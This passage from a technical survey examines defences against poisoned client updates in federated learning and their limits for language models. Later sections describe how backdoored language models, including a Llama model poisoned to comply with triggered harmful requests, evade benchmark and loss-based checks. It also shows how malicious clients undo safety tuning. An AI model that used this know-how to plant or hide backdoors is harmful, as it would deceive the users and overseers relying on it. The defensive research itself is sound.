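The tests covered crude faults, and the comparison with the guiding update is loose. The harmful update p from the two-task example would pass if it came from a client with an honest sample of task A, because its inner product with a is positive and it is only 12% longer than a. Prakash and colleagues also give a convergence proof, but it does not guarantee progress, because its bound on the distance to the best model grows each round. The bound is multiplied each round by a factor of at least √(1 − r²/4) + (1 + ε)r/2, which always exceeds 1. Here ε is the upper limit on the ratio of lengths, and r, which is positive and at most 1, depends on the shape of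 the loss.

A client that lies about its data can defeat DiverseFL more directly. If it gives the enclave a sample with false labels and then trains on similar data, its poisoned updates will match its guiding updates. The enclave hides the sample from the operator, so the operator cannot check for false labels. Prakash and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that clients are honest but may malfunction during training. That assumption is reasonable for the accredited hospitals in their example, which are bound by agreements and care about their reputations, but not for anonymous participants. To use the method with anonymous participants, the server would need a way to check a client's claim that its data is unusual, perhaps by comparing it with other clients that have similar data.

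### Fine-tuning language models for different tasks

Federated fine-tuning can work even when clients have different tasks. Ren and colleagues describe FedIT, in which clients with varied instruction tasks trained LoRA adapters for the seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-7B. The server averaged the adapters, with good results. In another system, which combined prompts learned by the clients, differences in data and objectives reduced performance by 5–10% compared with central training. But an average includes every client, so these results do not show what would happen if the server dropped the updates that scored worst.

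No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a validation-based defence while clients fine-tune a language model for different tasks or languages. It is therefore unknown how often such a defence would reject an honest client whose data is in an uncommon language.

FedVal and DiverseFL would both be harder to use here. FedVal would need validation examples for every task and a loss that is comparable across tasks. DiverseFL would have to train the language model inside the enclave, and even with LoRA the enclave would have to run the full model. The enclave in the DiverseFL experiments had 128 MB of memory, too little to hold even the CIFAR-10 image classifier all at once. Prakash and colleagues note that newer processors offer up to a terabyte.

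Two recent defences for language models do not use validation scores. *ProtegoFed* (2026) looks for poisoned examples in the clients' training data. Each client summarises features of its own data, and the clients combine these summaries because one client's data may not be enough to reveal the poison. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains a classifier to distinguish malicious LoRA updates from harmless ones. The classifier worked with several language models and different proportions of malicious clients, but it needs retraining or adaptation for each new base model. It may also become less reliable in long training runs, as honest updates come to differ from those it was trained on.

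## Using the clients' own data for validation

The clients' combined data represents the model's intended task better than any data the server could collect. The server can therefore send models to some of the clients, who act as validators by testing the models on their own examples and reporting the results. The server no longer needs clean data of its own, but it now depends on validators who may lie, approving a poisoned model or rejecting a good one. Validators also receive models built from other clients' updates, and these models may reveal those clients' private data.

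### Why secure aggregation conflicts with scoring

Keeping data on a client's device does not fully protect it, because an attacker who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct training images from it. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates without revealing any single one.

One way to do this is secret sharing. Suppose client A's update is 7, client B's is 12, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. Client A sends 52 to one server and 55 to another, which add up to 107, or 7 after wrapping. Client B sends 81 to the first server and 31 to the second, which add up to 112, or 12 after wrapping. The first server's total is 33 after wrapping, and the second's is 86. These add up to 119, which wraps to 19, the correct sum. Each share looks random by itself, so neither server learns either update.

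Updates are easy to sum because each server can add its own shares, but scoring them is harder because Krum has to compare individual updates and Zeno has to run the model with each one. *CQSA* (2026), a proposal for secure aggregation, acknowledges that hiding the updates limits the server's ability to detect Byzantine clients. According to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), it is unclear whether rules such as the median and Multi-Krum are compatible with existing protocols, which mainly compute sums and averages.

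Cryptographic proofs solve part of the problem. In *Armadillo* (2025), each client proves that it followed the protocol correctly, so the server gets the true sum even if some clients try to disrupt the calculation. Other systems have clients prove that the norm of their update does not exceed a limit. But a client can satisfy both requirements and still send a poisoned update.

### BaFFLe: a vote on each new model

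Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, avoid the conflict by testing only the aggregated model, which secure aggregation reveals anyway. One round goes as follows:

1. A random group of clients trains the model, and the server aggregates their updates into a new one.
2. The server picks n validators at random from all the clients. It sends them the new model and the last ℓ + 1 models that it accepted.
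3. Each validator runs these models on its own data. For every class, it measures how often the model misses examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it.
4. The validator works out how these error rates changed from each model to the next. With ten classes, each change is a list of 20 numbers.
5. It votes to reject the new model if the latest change is an outlier. To decide this, it compares how close the change lies to its nearest neighbours with how close those neighbours lie to theirs.
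6. If at least q validators vote to reject, the server discards the new model and goes back to the previous one.

The test assumes that honest training changes the error rates gradually and that planting a backdoor disturbs those of one or two classes. It can therefore detect a backdoor that has such side effects even if no validator has an example of the trigger. An attacker can try to suppress the side effects but can check the result only on its own data.

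The experiments divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and FEMNIST among 3,550. In each attack, a single client tried to replace the shared model, for example with one that classified cars in front of a striped background as birds. In the main test, with n = 10, q = 5 and ℓ = 20, the validators caught every attack. They wrongly rejected 2–3% of the clean CIFAR-10 models and none of the FEMNIST ones. When the server ran the same test alone on a small share of the CIFAR-10 data, it rejected 11–19% of the clean models.

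Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who tuned each poisoned update to pass the test on the attacker's own data. They repeated this with three divisions of the data between clients and server. The validators missed 11% of these attacks in one division and none in the others, while the server alone missed a third in two of the three divisions.

Detection depended heavily on ℓ, the number of past models. With ℓ = 10, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST, and with ℓ = 30 the validators missed up to 60% of those on CIFAR-10. An operator who has no attacks to test against would find it hard to choose ℓ. The method is also unsuitable for early training, when error rates change sharply even without an attack. In the test that started from an untrained model, the researchers switched it on only after about 500 rounds.

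### How many lying voters BaFFLe can tolerate

Suppose three of ten validators are malicious. The server has to require at least four votes for rejection, or the three could block every clean model. But then at least four of the seven honest validators have to notice a poisoned model for it to be rejected. In the tuned attacks, sometimes only about half of the validators noticed. From this, Andreina and colleagues estimate that BaFFLe can tolerate three malicious validators among ten. This seems optimistic, because if each honest validator has an even chance of noticing, four or more of the seven will do so only half the time.

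The server also has to accept or reject a whole round at once. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield* that attackers could poison every round and so stop training altogether. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and ten contribute to each round, about two-thirds of rounds include at least one malicious client. Even a perfect vote would discard those rounds, along with all the honest updates in them, and the server would not learn which clients were responsible.

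### FLShield: testing blends of updates

FLShield can reject some updates and keep the others. To protect privacy, it does not show validators any individual update. The server mixes several updates into what Kabir and colleagues call a representative model, and the validators test that. There are two ways to build one:

- In the bijective version, each update ω has its own representative model, G + 0.25ω + 0.75s. Here G is the current shared model and s is an average of the other updates, weighted by how closely they point in the same direction as ω. Updates that point the opposite way get no weight.
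- In the cluster version, the server sorts similar updates into groups and averages each group. This needs fewer tests but may mix honest and poisoned updates, so it is better suited to systems with many clients.

The validators and the server then do the following:

1. Each validator measures, class by class, how much lower its loss is with the representative model than with the current model. It uses 10 to 30 examples per class and leaves out any class for which it has too few.
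2. The server estimates the missing values and discards reports that differ too much from the rest.
3. It averages the remaining reports and gives each representative model the score of its worst class.
4. It keeps the better half of the representative models and goes back to the individual updates behind them. It shortens any that are too long and averages them.

Scoring by the worst class helps against targeted attacks, which may damage only one class. In a test on CIFAR-10 where attackers relabelled cars as trucks, the final model recognised 84% of cars with worst-class scoring and 73% with scores averaged over classes.

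Blending also makes the test more reliable, because a model trained on one client's data may do badly on another's even if both clients are honest. The defence failed when validators tested the individual updates without blending. Attackers could not reconstruct recognisable training images from the representative models.

### Why loss revealed what accuracy missed

Kabir and colleagues repeated the car-and-truck test with a version of FLShield that measured the change in accuracy for each class instead of the change in loss. This version accepted 26% of the malicious representative models, and the final model recognised only 25% of cars. The version that used loss accepted none of the malicious models, and its final model recognised 89% of cars. In a backdoor attack, the accuracy scores of malicious and honest representative models were indistinguishable.

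As with the error-rate test ERR, the small number of examples probably explains much of this, since one changed prediction among 10 to 30 examples moves a class's accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points. Loss can reveal a backdoor because the attacking client fills part of each batch with poisoned examples, so its update lowers the loss on clean examples less than an honest client's update does. Attackers could pass the test by using very few poisoned examples, but then the model did not learn the backdoor even under plain averaging. Other attacks can leave scores on clean data almost unchanged.

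### Filtering false reports

A server can recognise false reports more easily when honest clients' reports agree. Measuring each class separately helps them agree, because a validator with many pictures of coats and one with few can still agree on how much a model improves on coats. In a test with ten groups of clients, each with mostly one class, reports from different groups were almost as similar as reports from the same group (average distances of 0.0128 and 0.0126).

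The researchers then let malicious validators, who made up 40% of clients, change their reports just enough to get poisoned updates into the better half. Without the filter for unusual reports, the bijective version caught only 10% of the poisoned updates, and the final model recognised 16% of cars. With the filter, it caught all of them, and the model recognised 83% of cars. Against a backdoor, the cluster version caught 90% of poisoned updates, and the backdoor worked only 2.5% of the time.

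These results depend on an honest majority. The bijective version rejects half of the updates even when nobody attacks, because the server always keeps half of the representative models. In FLShield's basic form, the server can also read every individual update. To prevent this, Kabir and colleagues suggest splitting each update between two servers, as in the example with 7 and 12, and having the servers build the representative models jointly.

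Choosing validators more carefully can also help. In *FedBlock* (2024), where validators send scores to a program on a blockchain, results got worse when 10–30% of the validators gave random or reversed scores. Accepting only clients with a trust score above 1/2 as validators removed this effect in the CIFAR-10 test. This threshold would presumably help less against a client that behaves well until it has earned trust.

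In *DICE* (2026), each validator submits a hash, a short code computed from its result, before anyone reveals a result. This stops validators from copying one another or changing their answers after seeing the others'. Colluding validators could still agree on a false result in advance, so the method needs enough honest validators to outvote them.

### SLVR: scoring updates that nobody sees

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) scores individual updates without revealing them. It uses secure multiparty computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result from secret shares and learn nothing else about the inputs. The computers can be separate servers or a committee of clients, as long as fewer than half of them are corrupt.

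Suppose that at most c of the m clients are malicious. In each round:

1. Every client splits its update and a sample of its training data into shares and sends them to the nodes.
2. For each client, the nodes choose 2c + 1 clients at random, whose samples they will use to test its update.
3. On each sample, they compute how much more accurate the client's model is than the current shared model. They drop the c/2 highest and c/2 lowest results and average the rest.
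4. They rank the clients by this score and keep the best m − c. They also reject any update longer than a set multiple of the median length.
5. They multiply each accepted update by 1 and each rejected one by 0, then add them up. They reveal only the total, so nobody learns which updates failed.

A cross-client check tests one client's model on another client's data. Proof-based systems usually check each client's update separately, against a simple condition such as a length limit. SLVR can in principle compute any score from several clients' private data. One alternative that Choi and colleagues tested is the model's average confidence in its predictions. This takes less computation, but it doesn't use the correct answers, so a model that is confidently wrong could score well.

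Malicious clients can't report false scores, because the nodes calculate them, but they can supply false validation data. With 100 clients and c = 10, the nodes test each update on samples from 21 clients, so most of the samples always come from honest clients. But the nodes drop only the five highest and five lowest results, so if six or more of the 21 clients are malicious, some of their results can remain and distort the average. This happens in about 0.5% of random draws.

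### The conditions behind the 50% claim

Choi and colleagues report that SLVR outperforms earlier methods by up to 50% under adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. The table shows accuracy after 500 rounds of such attacks, when ten of the 100 clients are malicious and the data is moderately heterogeneous. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Check | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
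|---|---|---|---|
| Length, limit based on the median update | 88.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Length, limit based on public data | 45.4% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Distance from an update trained on public data | 96.5% | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| Direction compared with the last global update | 86.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| SLVR with accuracy | 97.4% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

The 50% is thus a difference in percentage points on CIFAR-10. The gap between SLVR and the best alternative is 44 points on CIFAR-10 and less than one point on MNIST. Against simpler attacks, such as flipped labels, most methods performed about equally well. The comparison included only checks that secure systems had already used, so it does not show whether SLVR would do better than FLShield.

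In the attack on SLVR, malicious clients could set their validation results to the best or worst possible value, which real data might not achieve. But they sent only poisoned models that they expected to rank among the better half of the honest models, although SLVR keeps 90% of all updates. A less cautious attacker might do more damage by sending models that rank lower.

### When the clients' data changes

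The clients can send new samples every round, so the validation data changes with the training data. In one test, 100 clients trained on MNIST digits. After every 100 or 250 rounds, either 20 of them switched to the house numbers in SVHN or 20 new clients with SVHN data joined. SLVR learned both kinds of image. Checks with length or distance limits based on MNIST data rejected every update from the SVHN clients, because these updates were too long.

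The length limit based on the median update had the same problem. SLVR normally uses such a limit, but Choi and colleagues switched it off for this test to evaluate the cross-client checks alone, so the result does not show that the full defence would adapt as well.

### The price of secure computation

Nodes can add secret shares separately, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers. Running a neural network on secret data takes a very large number of multiplications. Choi and colleagues measured the overhead on a single laptop that simulated three nodes and the network between them. The table gives their figures for ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, for 20 clients and ten validation examples per sample.

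| Step | Local network | Wide-area network | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length check | 370 s | 818 s | 9.6 GB |
| Cross-client accuracy check | 429 s | 3,471 s | 2.2 GB |
| Selecting the best updates | 3 s | 24 s | under 1 MB |

The figures for the accuracy check appear to cover only one client's update, tested on five samples. The paper gives the number of tests as 2c + 1, and the time grows almost exactly in proportion to this number between 10 and 20 clients. If the figures do cover only one update, testing all 20 one after another over a wide-area network would take about 19 hours per round. Running the tests in parallel on more machines would reduce this time. The measurements also assume that the nodes follow the protocol and at most try to spy on the data. Protecting against nodes that cheat would take longer.

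*PRoVeFL* (2026) is a more general framework that lets servers run many existing robust aggregation methods on masked, encrypted updates. Secure hardware can replace much of the cryptography. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), the server sends individual models to secure enclaves on the clients' machines, and the enclaves check the models' hidden-layer outputs for signs of a backdoor. Each client's data stays on its own machine, but the clients need suitable hardware and must trust it.

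### From image classifiers to language models

The largest model used to test each of the three designs was a version of ResNet-18. BaFFLe's took up about 10 MB, FLShield's was a lightweight version, and SLVR's had about 11 million weights. A language model with seven billion weights has over 600 times as many as SLVR's.

BaFFLe sends each validator 21 past models, which take up about 200 MB in total. If each model had seven billion weights stored at two bytes per weight, the 21 models would take up 294 GB. Sending LoRA adapters instead would solve this size problem. A rank-8 adapter for two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers takes up about 8 MB, so 21 of them would take up only 176 MB. But every validator would still have to store and run the full language model. *DICE* addresses this with a method for validators who cannot run a whole pretrained model.

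BaFFLe and FLShield also rely on errors or losses for each class, and free text has no obvious classes. Kabir and colleagues say that extending FLShield to text generation seems challenging. SLVR's framework could use a different score, but even if clients trained only adapters, the nodes would still have to run the validation text through the whole model under secure computation. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and more clients still require a lot of computation, and call for more efficient ways to run models on secret data.

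## Poisoned updates that score well

A validation score is an average over a limited number of examples, whether the server or the clients run the test. A poisoned update can score well if its harm doesn't affect that average, or affects it too little to measure.

### What a good score guarantees

Suppose the server applies an update and measures the model's error rate on n random examples. If the update does not depend on those examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how misleading the measurement can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error rate lies within

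√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true error rate on the distribution that the examples came from. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this margin is 13.6 percentage points with 100 examples and 1.4 points with 10,000. A server that tests 100 updates on the same examples, and wants all 100 margins to hold at once, has to divide δ by 100. The margins then widen to 20.4 and 2.0 points. These are worst-case figures, and comparing two models on the same examples is usually more precise.

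The guarantee has three blind spots:

- It covers only the average over one distribution. The model can behave in any way on inputs that are absent from the distribution or too rare to affect the average.
- It has a margin of error. Harm smaller than the margin can pass in every round and build up.
- It requires the update to be independent of the examples, so it doesn't hold if the attacker knows the examples, or can infer them, and fits the update to them.

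### Inputs missing from the validation set

If one input in 1,000 is of a particular kind, a random set of 100 examples will contain none of that kind about 90% of the time. The server needs about 3,000 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single example would make up only 1/3,000 of the score. Inputs with an artificial backdoor trigger normally don't occur in clean data.

The 2020 paper *Attack of the Tails* showed that a backdoor doesn't need an artificial trigger. Its "edge-case" backdoors affect natural inputs that a model would normally handle correctly but that are rare or absent in the training and test data. In one experiment, the attackers made a CIFAR-10 classifier label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no pictures of that airline's planes, so a validation set drawn from it wouldn't either. In another experiment, a model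 classified sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. These failures would mostly affect small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting.

The researchers planted edge-case backdoors in five tasks where 0.5–1% of clients were malicious. Before the attacks, the models' accuracy on ordinary data was 77.7% for CIFAR-10, 88% for handwritten digits, 69.0% for ImageNet photographs, 75% for the sentiment of tweets and 18.9% for next-word prediction. The attackers trained their models to do well on both ordinary data and the backdoor. The backdoors became less successful as more honest clients held correctly labelled examples of the same inputs, but the attack was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of these examples.

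None of the defences in these experiments used validation data, so the evidence on validation is indirect. But the paper also has a theorem that bears on it directly. Suppose that slightly altering the edge-case inputs is enough to make the current model misclassify them. Then, under a condition on one layer of the network, some change to that layer's weights makes the model misclassify the unaltered inputs while leaving its output on every ordinary example exactly the same. If no layer's weight matrix has a norm above 1, the size of this change is at most

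ε√k / ρ

where

- ε is the largest alteration needed.
- k is the number of edge-case inputs.
- ρ measures how easily the layer can tell all the examples apart.

If the ordinary examples include the server's validation set, neither loss nor accuracy on that set can reveal the change. But the condition can hold only if the layer takes in at least as many numbers per example as there are examples in total. A layer that takes in 512 numbers could meet this condition for a validation set of 100 images but not for one of 2,500. With the larger set, the theorem no longer shows that a backdoor can have no effect on validation results, though the effect might still be too small to notice.

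There is also no known efficient way to check a model exhaustively. The paper proves that deciding whether a network agrees with a reference function on every possible input is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, and particular backdoors may be much easier to find.

### Benchmark scores of backdoored language models

The best evidence for language models comes from central training, where one organisation holds all the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of poisoned documents. These were designed to create a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data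 as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

These numbers can't be converted into a number of malicious clients or updates in federated learning. But the researchers also ran ordinary benchmarks on some backdoored models, and the results show that such tests do little to detect backdoors.

One of these models was Pythia-6.9B, an open model that the researchers trained to switch from English to German after a trigger. On eight standard benchmarks, the backdoored model scored between 1.0 percentage point lower and 0.6 points higher than the clean model. When the researchers retested the clean model, its score on one benchmark differed from the published figure by 1.5 points, more than any difference between the clean and backdoored models.

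They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, so that it would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. The table compares this model with the original and with one fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples. The ARC tests contain science questions, PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful.

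| Test | Original | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

A server choosing between the two fine-tuned models by number of correct answers would have picked the backdoored one. Souly and colleagues suggest this model kept more of its abilities because its training data was more varied. They also note that part of the drop in both models came from failing to answer with the letter of the chosen option. The comparison involves only one model of each kind and 100 questions per test. If the two models' answers are treated as independent samples, only the gap on ARC Easy is clearly larger than chance would explain.

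### Small harms that add up

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the difference between two updates' losses has a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples. With 100 validation examples, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.01. If a poisoned update leaves the loss 0.002 higher than an honest one would, the server will still choose it in about 42% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, if none of the damage is undone, the loss ends up about 0.084 higher than with honest updates alone, more than eight times the standard error of one round's measurement.

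A server could also watch the shared model's error over time and return to an earlier version if the error suddenly rises. Fang and colleagues point out that this wouldn't have stopped their attacks, because the training error still fell until the model converged. Even when they let the server keep the model from the round with the lowest test error, their attacks on a digit-recognition neural network raised the final error by 590% with Krum, 100% with the trimmed mean and 83% with the median.

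Those attacks were not designed to stay below the noise of a validation test, and LFR, the leave-one-out loss test, detected the one built for the trimmed mean. So a validation test can sometimes detect gradual harm to the whole model.

Backdoors can also build up gradually. In *Attack of the Tails*, attackers who rarely took part still planted the backdoor if training went on long enough.

### Attackers who know the validation examples

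Zeno draws its validation examples after clients submit their updates, but this hides only which examples the server uses. An attacker who knows that the examples come from a public benchmark can fit the update to the whole benchmark. This is harder than fitting it to four images, but Hoeffding's guarantee no longer applies. Even a private set can leak slowly if the server reuses it and clients can find out which updates the server kept.

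In most published tests, the attackers had less knowledge than this. Those who attacked Zeno, ERR and LFR did not fit their updates to the validation examples. BaFFLe's attackers could tune their updates only on their own data, and the validators caught most of these attacks. SLVR also performed well, but against attackers who sent only updates they expected to rank well.

FLTrust withstood an attacker who knew the server's own update, which is the only thing FLTrust compares other updates with. But that attack tried to raise the overall error rate, so its failure doesn't show what a backdoor attacker with the same knowledge could achieve. None of these tests shows what happens when an attacker has the exact examples that a rule uses to select updates by validation loss.

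An attacker may also influence the validation examples. *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* (Bi and Li, 2024) considers a server that uses a foundation model to generate synthetic training data. An attacker with access to the server's requests to that model can make it produce examples with a trigger and the wrong label. The server uses this data to combine the clients' models, so the backdoor reaches every client even if all of them are honest. If a server used such data for validation instead, it would give higher scores to updates that learned the backdoor.

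### Possible countermeasures

Drawing fresh validation examples each round makes it harder to fit updates to them, and also lets the server average a client's scores over time. In the example above, averaging over 100 rounds cuts the standard error from 0.01 to 0.001, so a harm of 0.002 per round is two standard errors from zero. But this requires the client to take part often under the same identity, and an attacker can get around it by spreading the harm over many clients. Fresh examples from the same source also have the same gaps as the earlier ones.

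Size penalties and norm limits restrict how much one update can change the model, so they work best against attacks that need a large change. An edge-case backdoor may not need one. The theorem's bound on the change is small when small alterations to an input already fool the model and there are few edge-case inputs. In the experiments, attackers who controlled the size of their updates got past every defence tested, including norm clipping, which shrinks any update above a set length. Clipping slowed attackers who only poisoned their training data, but did not stop them.

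Measuring loss instead of accuracy can reveal a backdoor that makes the model less confident on clean examples, as FLShield's results showed. But the loss gives no information about inputs missing from the validation set.

The server can add examples with a suspected trigger to the validation set, but it has to guess the trigger closely. The backdoored Llama model behaved normally on 93% of harmful requests that contained a similar phrase instead of the real trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 125 trillion possible three-word sequences, and a trigger can also be a writing style or a topic. Some methods estimate the trigger from the model itself, but Bi and Li consider this too slow to repeat throughout federated training. An inexact guess may work immediately after poisoning, when the Pythia model also responded to some phrases that resembled its trigger, but this effect faded quickly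 with further clean training.

Bi and Li propose a defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger. Poisoned inputs often cause unusually large values in a network's hidden layers, so the server caps these values. It sets the caps as tight as it can without greatly changing the model's outputs on synthetic data. Clients don't receive the caps until training ends, so attackers can't adapt their updates to them. Bi and Li report that this outperformed existing defences in image classification. The method relies on the backdoor producing large values, which some attacks may not do.

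Further clean training can also weaken a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, it did so slowly during pretraining. Fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero when all the poisoned data had come at the start. In federated learning, however, attackers who remain among the clients can keep submitting poisoned updates.

### Which guarantees cover backdoors

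The theorems for Zeno and Zeno++ limit the gradient of the average loss, so they protect only against untargeted poisoning. A backdoor that raises the loss by 10 on one input in a million raises the average loss by only 0.00001, and that input has a weight of only one millionth in the gradient of the average. A model can therefore meet either theorem's limit and still have the backdoor. FedGreed's guarantee of doing at least as well as any honest client's model has the same limitation, because it concerns only the loss on the server's trusted data.

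FLTrust's theorem is a partial exception, because it limits the distance between the trained model and the best one. If that distance is small enough, the two models behave almost identically on any given input, including one with a trigger. But the theorem does not apply to neural networks, and the evidence that FLTrust stops backdoors in them is only experimental.

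## Choosing a measure for a large model

A digit classifier has one task, and every test image has one correct label, so the better of two versions is the one that makes fewer mistakes. People use a large language model to answer questions, write code, translate and give advice, and most of these tasks have many acceptable answers. An update can improve the model's code but make its translations worse. The server's operator therefore has to decide what counts as better before the server can select updates. Ren and colleagues considered that question unsettled in 2024.

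### Four kinds of measure

- **Next-token loss.** A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The validation loss is the average over a set of texts.
- **Benchmark accuracy.** The model answers a fixed set of questions, and a program checks each answer against a key or, for code, by running tests.
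- **Judge scores.** Another model reads each answer and grades it. In MT-Bench, a common example, the judge grades answers to 80 open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10.
- **Safety tests.** The model receives harmful requests, and a rule or a judge decides which responses are safe. AdvBench, for example, contains 520 harmful instructions.

| Measure | Resolution | Coverage | How an attacker could raise the score |
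|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | Tiny shifts in probability | Any text, but not what the model writes by itself | Train on the validation texts or similar ones |
| Benchmark accuracy | One changed answer | Tasks with checkable answers | Memorise published questions and solutions |
| Judge score | One changed grade, if the judge is consistent | Open-ended answers | Imitate the style that the judge prefers |
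| Safety test | One changed response | The kinds of request in the test | Refuse those requests and comply with others |

### How small a difference accuracy can show

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from all the questions it might have contained. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy on 1,000 questions, this is about 1.4 percentage points. If a server tested two versions of the model on separate sets of this size, the difference in their accuracy would have a standard error of about 2 points.

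Testing both versions on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose this happens on 20 of 1,000 questions, or 2%. The difference is +1 or −1 on each of those questions and zero on the rest, so its variance per question is about 0.02 and the standard error of the overall difference is √(0.02/1,000), or 0.45 percentage points. If one version gets 12 of the 20 right and the other gets the remaining eight right, the gap is 0.4 points, which is less than one standard error. One client's effect in one round may well be smaller than that. With the same rate of disagreement, the server would need 80,000 questions for a true advantage of 0.1 points to reach two standard errors.

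Even these figures assume that a version always gives the same answer to the same question. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. If the model answered every question twice, one answer would be right and the other wrong on about a third of them. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be 1.8 points. The server can reduce this noise by averaging several answers to each question. If the answer is a single token, the server can instead use the model's probability for the correct token, which cuts the variance of the model's score by two-thirds in Miller's example.

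Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that this randomness usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. One comparison used 500 coding problems to test two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per problem, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging the results over five successive versions from each run raised the gap to 3.5. A server has only one version of each update, so it would have to generate several answers to every problem instead.

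Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times as large as the one that ignores this grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. A server that relied on such standard errors would accept some updates whose apparent gains were only noise.

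Judges also introduce errors. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of harmful responses but also marks 5% of safe ones as harmful. If it marks 7% of a model's responses as harmful, the true share is only about 2.4%. If these error rates are the same for two updates, the measured gap between them is 15% smaller than the true gap, but their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the errors depend on style. For example, if the judge gives long answers better scores, an update can improve its score just by making the model wordier.

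### What loss shows and what it hides

Loss responds to every shift in probability, so it can show changes too small to affect accuracy, as it did in the tests of image classifiers. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured this advantage for language models by replacing each benchmark's usual score with the loss on the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The ratio of signal (differences between models) to noise (random variation during training) rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

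But a small change in loss can accompany a large change in behaviour. Suppose a validation example consists of a harmful request and a refusal of 200 tokens, and the first token largely determines whether the model refuses. A poisoned update lowers the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.1, so the model now refuses about one in ten such requests instead of nine in ten. The loss on that token rises by ln 9, or 2.2. But the loss on each later token is calculated with the correct preceding text supplied, so the model may still predict the rest of the refusal equally well. The average loss on the reply then rises by only 0.011. If one validation example in 100 is like this and all are equally long, the overall loss rises by about 0.0001, which a slight improvement on ordinary text would outweigh.

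Loss can diverge from usefulness too, because it rewards a model for predicting the validation texts, including any mistakes and bad advice in them.

An experiment in *Safe-FedLLM* shows how much helpfulness and safety can diverge, although it measured helpfulness with a judge's grades rather than loss. Ten clients trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B. The honest clients used real chatbot conversations from the LMSYS-Chat collection, and the malicious ones used harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The table shows the share of AdvBench responses classed as safe by MD-Judge, a language model trained to recognise unsafe answers, and the Llama model's average grade on the first round of MT-Bench questions.

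| Malicious clients | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75.8% | 2.72 |
| 20% | 20.8% | 3.18 |
| 30% | 14.8% | 3.18 |
| 50% | 7.7% | 3.34 |

Selecting by helpfulness would have favoured the least safe of these models. The rise in helpfulness may be partly chance, because if single grades have a standard deviation of 3, the average of 80 grades has a standard error of 0.34. With WildChat, another collection of conversations, helpfulness fell from 4.17 without an attack to 3.88 with 50% malicious clients. In both cases, the loss of safety is far too large to be chance, and the helpfulness score did little or nothing to reveal it.

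### Poisoned clients in federated instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on instructions paired with suitable responses. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to show that malicious clients could use instruction tuning to undo a model's safety training. Three of their ten clients trained on harmful requests with harmful answers, either from a public dataset or written by another language model. Each client had 500 examples, and the server drew three clients in each of 100 rounds. The base model was Llama-2-7B with LoRA adapters.

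Ye and colleagues tested six existing defences, none of which uses validation data. They measured safety on AdvBench in three ways: a rule that looks for typical phrases, MD-Judge, and a reward model trained to predict human ratings. The table shows some of the results when the malicious clients used the public dataset and the honest ones used LMSYS-Chat.

| Method | Safe by the rule | Safe by MD-Judge | Helpfulness |
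|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 82.9% | 66.2% | 4.19 |
| Plain averaging | 49.8% | 26.0% | 4.14 |
| Median | 48.7% | 23.9% | 3.88 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.0% | 26.4% | 4.20 |
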